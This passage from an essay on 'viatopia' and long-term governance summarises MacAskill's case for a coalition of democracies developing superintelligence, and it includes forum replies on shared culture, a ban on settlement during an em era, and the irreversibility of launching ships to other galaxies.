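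A ban on settlement does much less to stop people losing what matters. If an unconstrained em era began during the ban, an em at the typical speed could live through more than seventy thousand years before the ban expired. By then, competition could have remade the people who were supposed to decide. The ban therefore needs the other protections, such as limits on altering minds, and these bring back the problem of looser rules elsewhere.

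MacAskill would not trust a single ruler to manage all this. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of the interview, MacAskill argues that people who win total power tend to have frightening personalities, as Stalin, Hitler and Mao did, and that they stop hearing the disagreement that helps people improve their views. He thinks any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian while countries are developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at everything. But he thinks five democracies in a coalition are unlikely to all become authoritarian at once, and each would want AI that refuses to help with a coup. Wiblin told him that some readers found the plan dystopian, because the coalition would have to eliminate its competitors to stay in the lead. MacAskill agreed that this was the main worry. He argued that a coalition would be safer than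 a project run by the US alone, but was undecided whether it would be better than leaving development to private companies.

In a forum reply, Charbel Raphael suggests combining local experiments with a budget for the most pressing problems, and treating viatopia as a shared culture that motivates people without dictating a destination. Creating that culture is the hard part, because shared values usually grow out of history rather than from design. Raphael cites the UN Charter as a precedent. Very different governments signed it, but they have often broken its principles, and an agreement to protect minds from alteration would have to be kept much more reliably.

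A reader of MacAskill's essay objected that most people are unwilling or unable to have such a discussion, so expecting a useful consensus is itself utopian. Another proposed a viatopia "all the way down", a society that never settles on a final answer about how to live and always stays open to improvement. People could reflect and correct themselves endlessly while still changing their institutions, bodies and minds. But they couldn't keep every option open forever. Once ships have left for other galaxies, nobody can call them back, and each year without a launch puts a few more galaxies out of reach as space expands.
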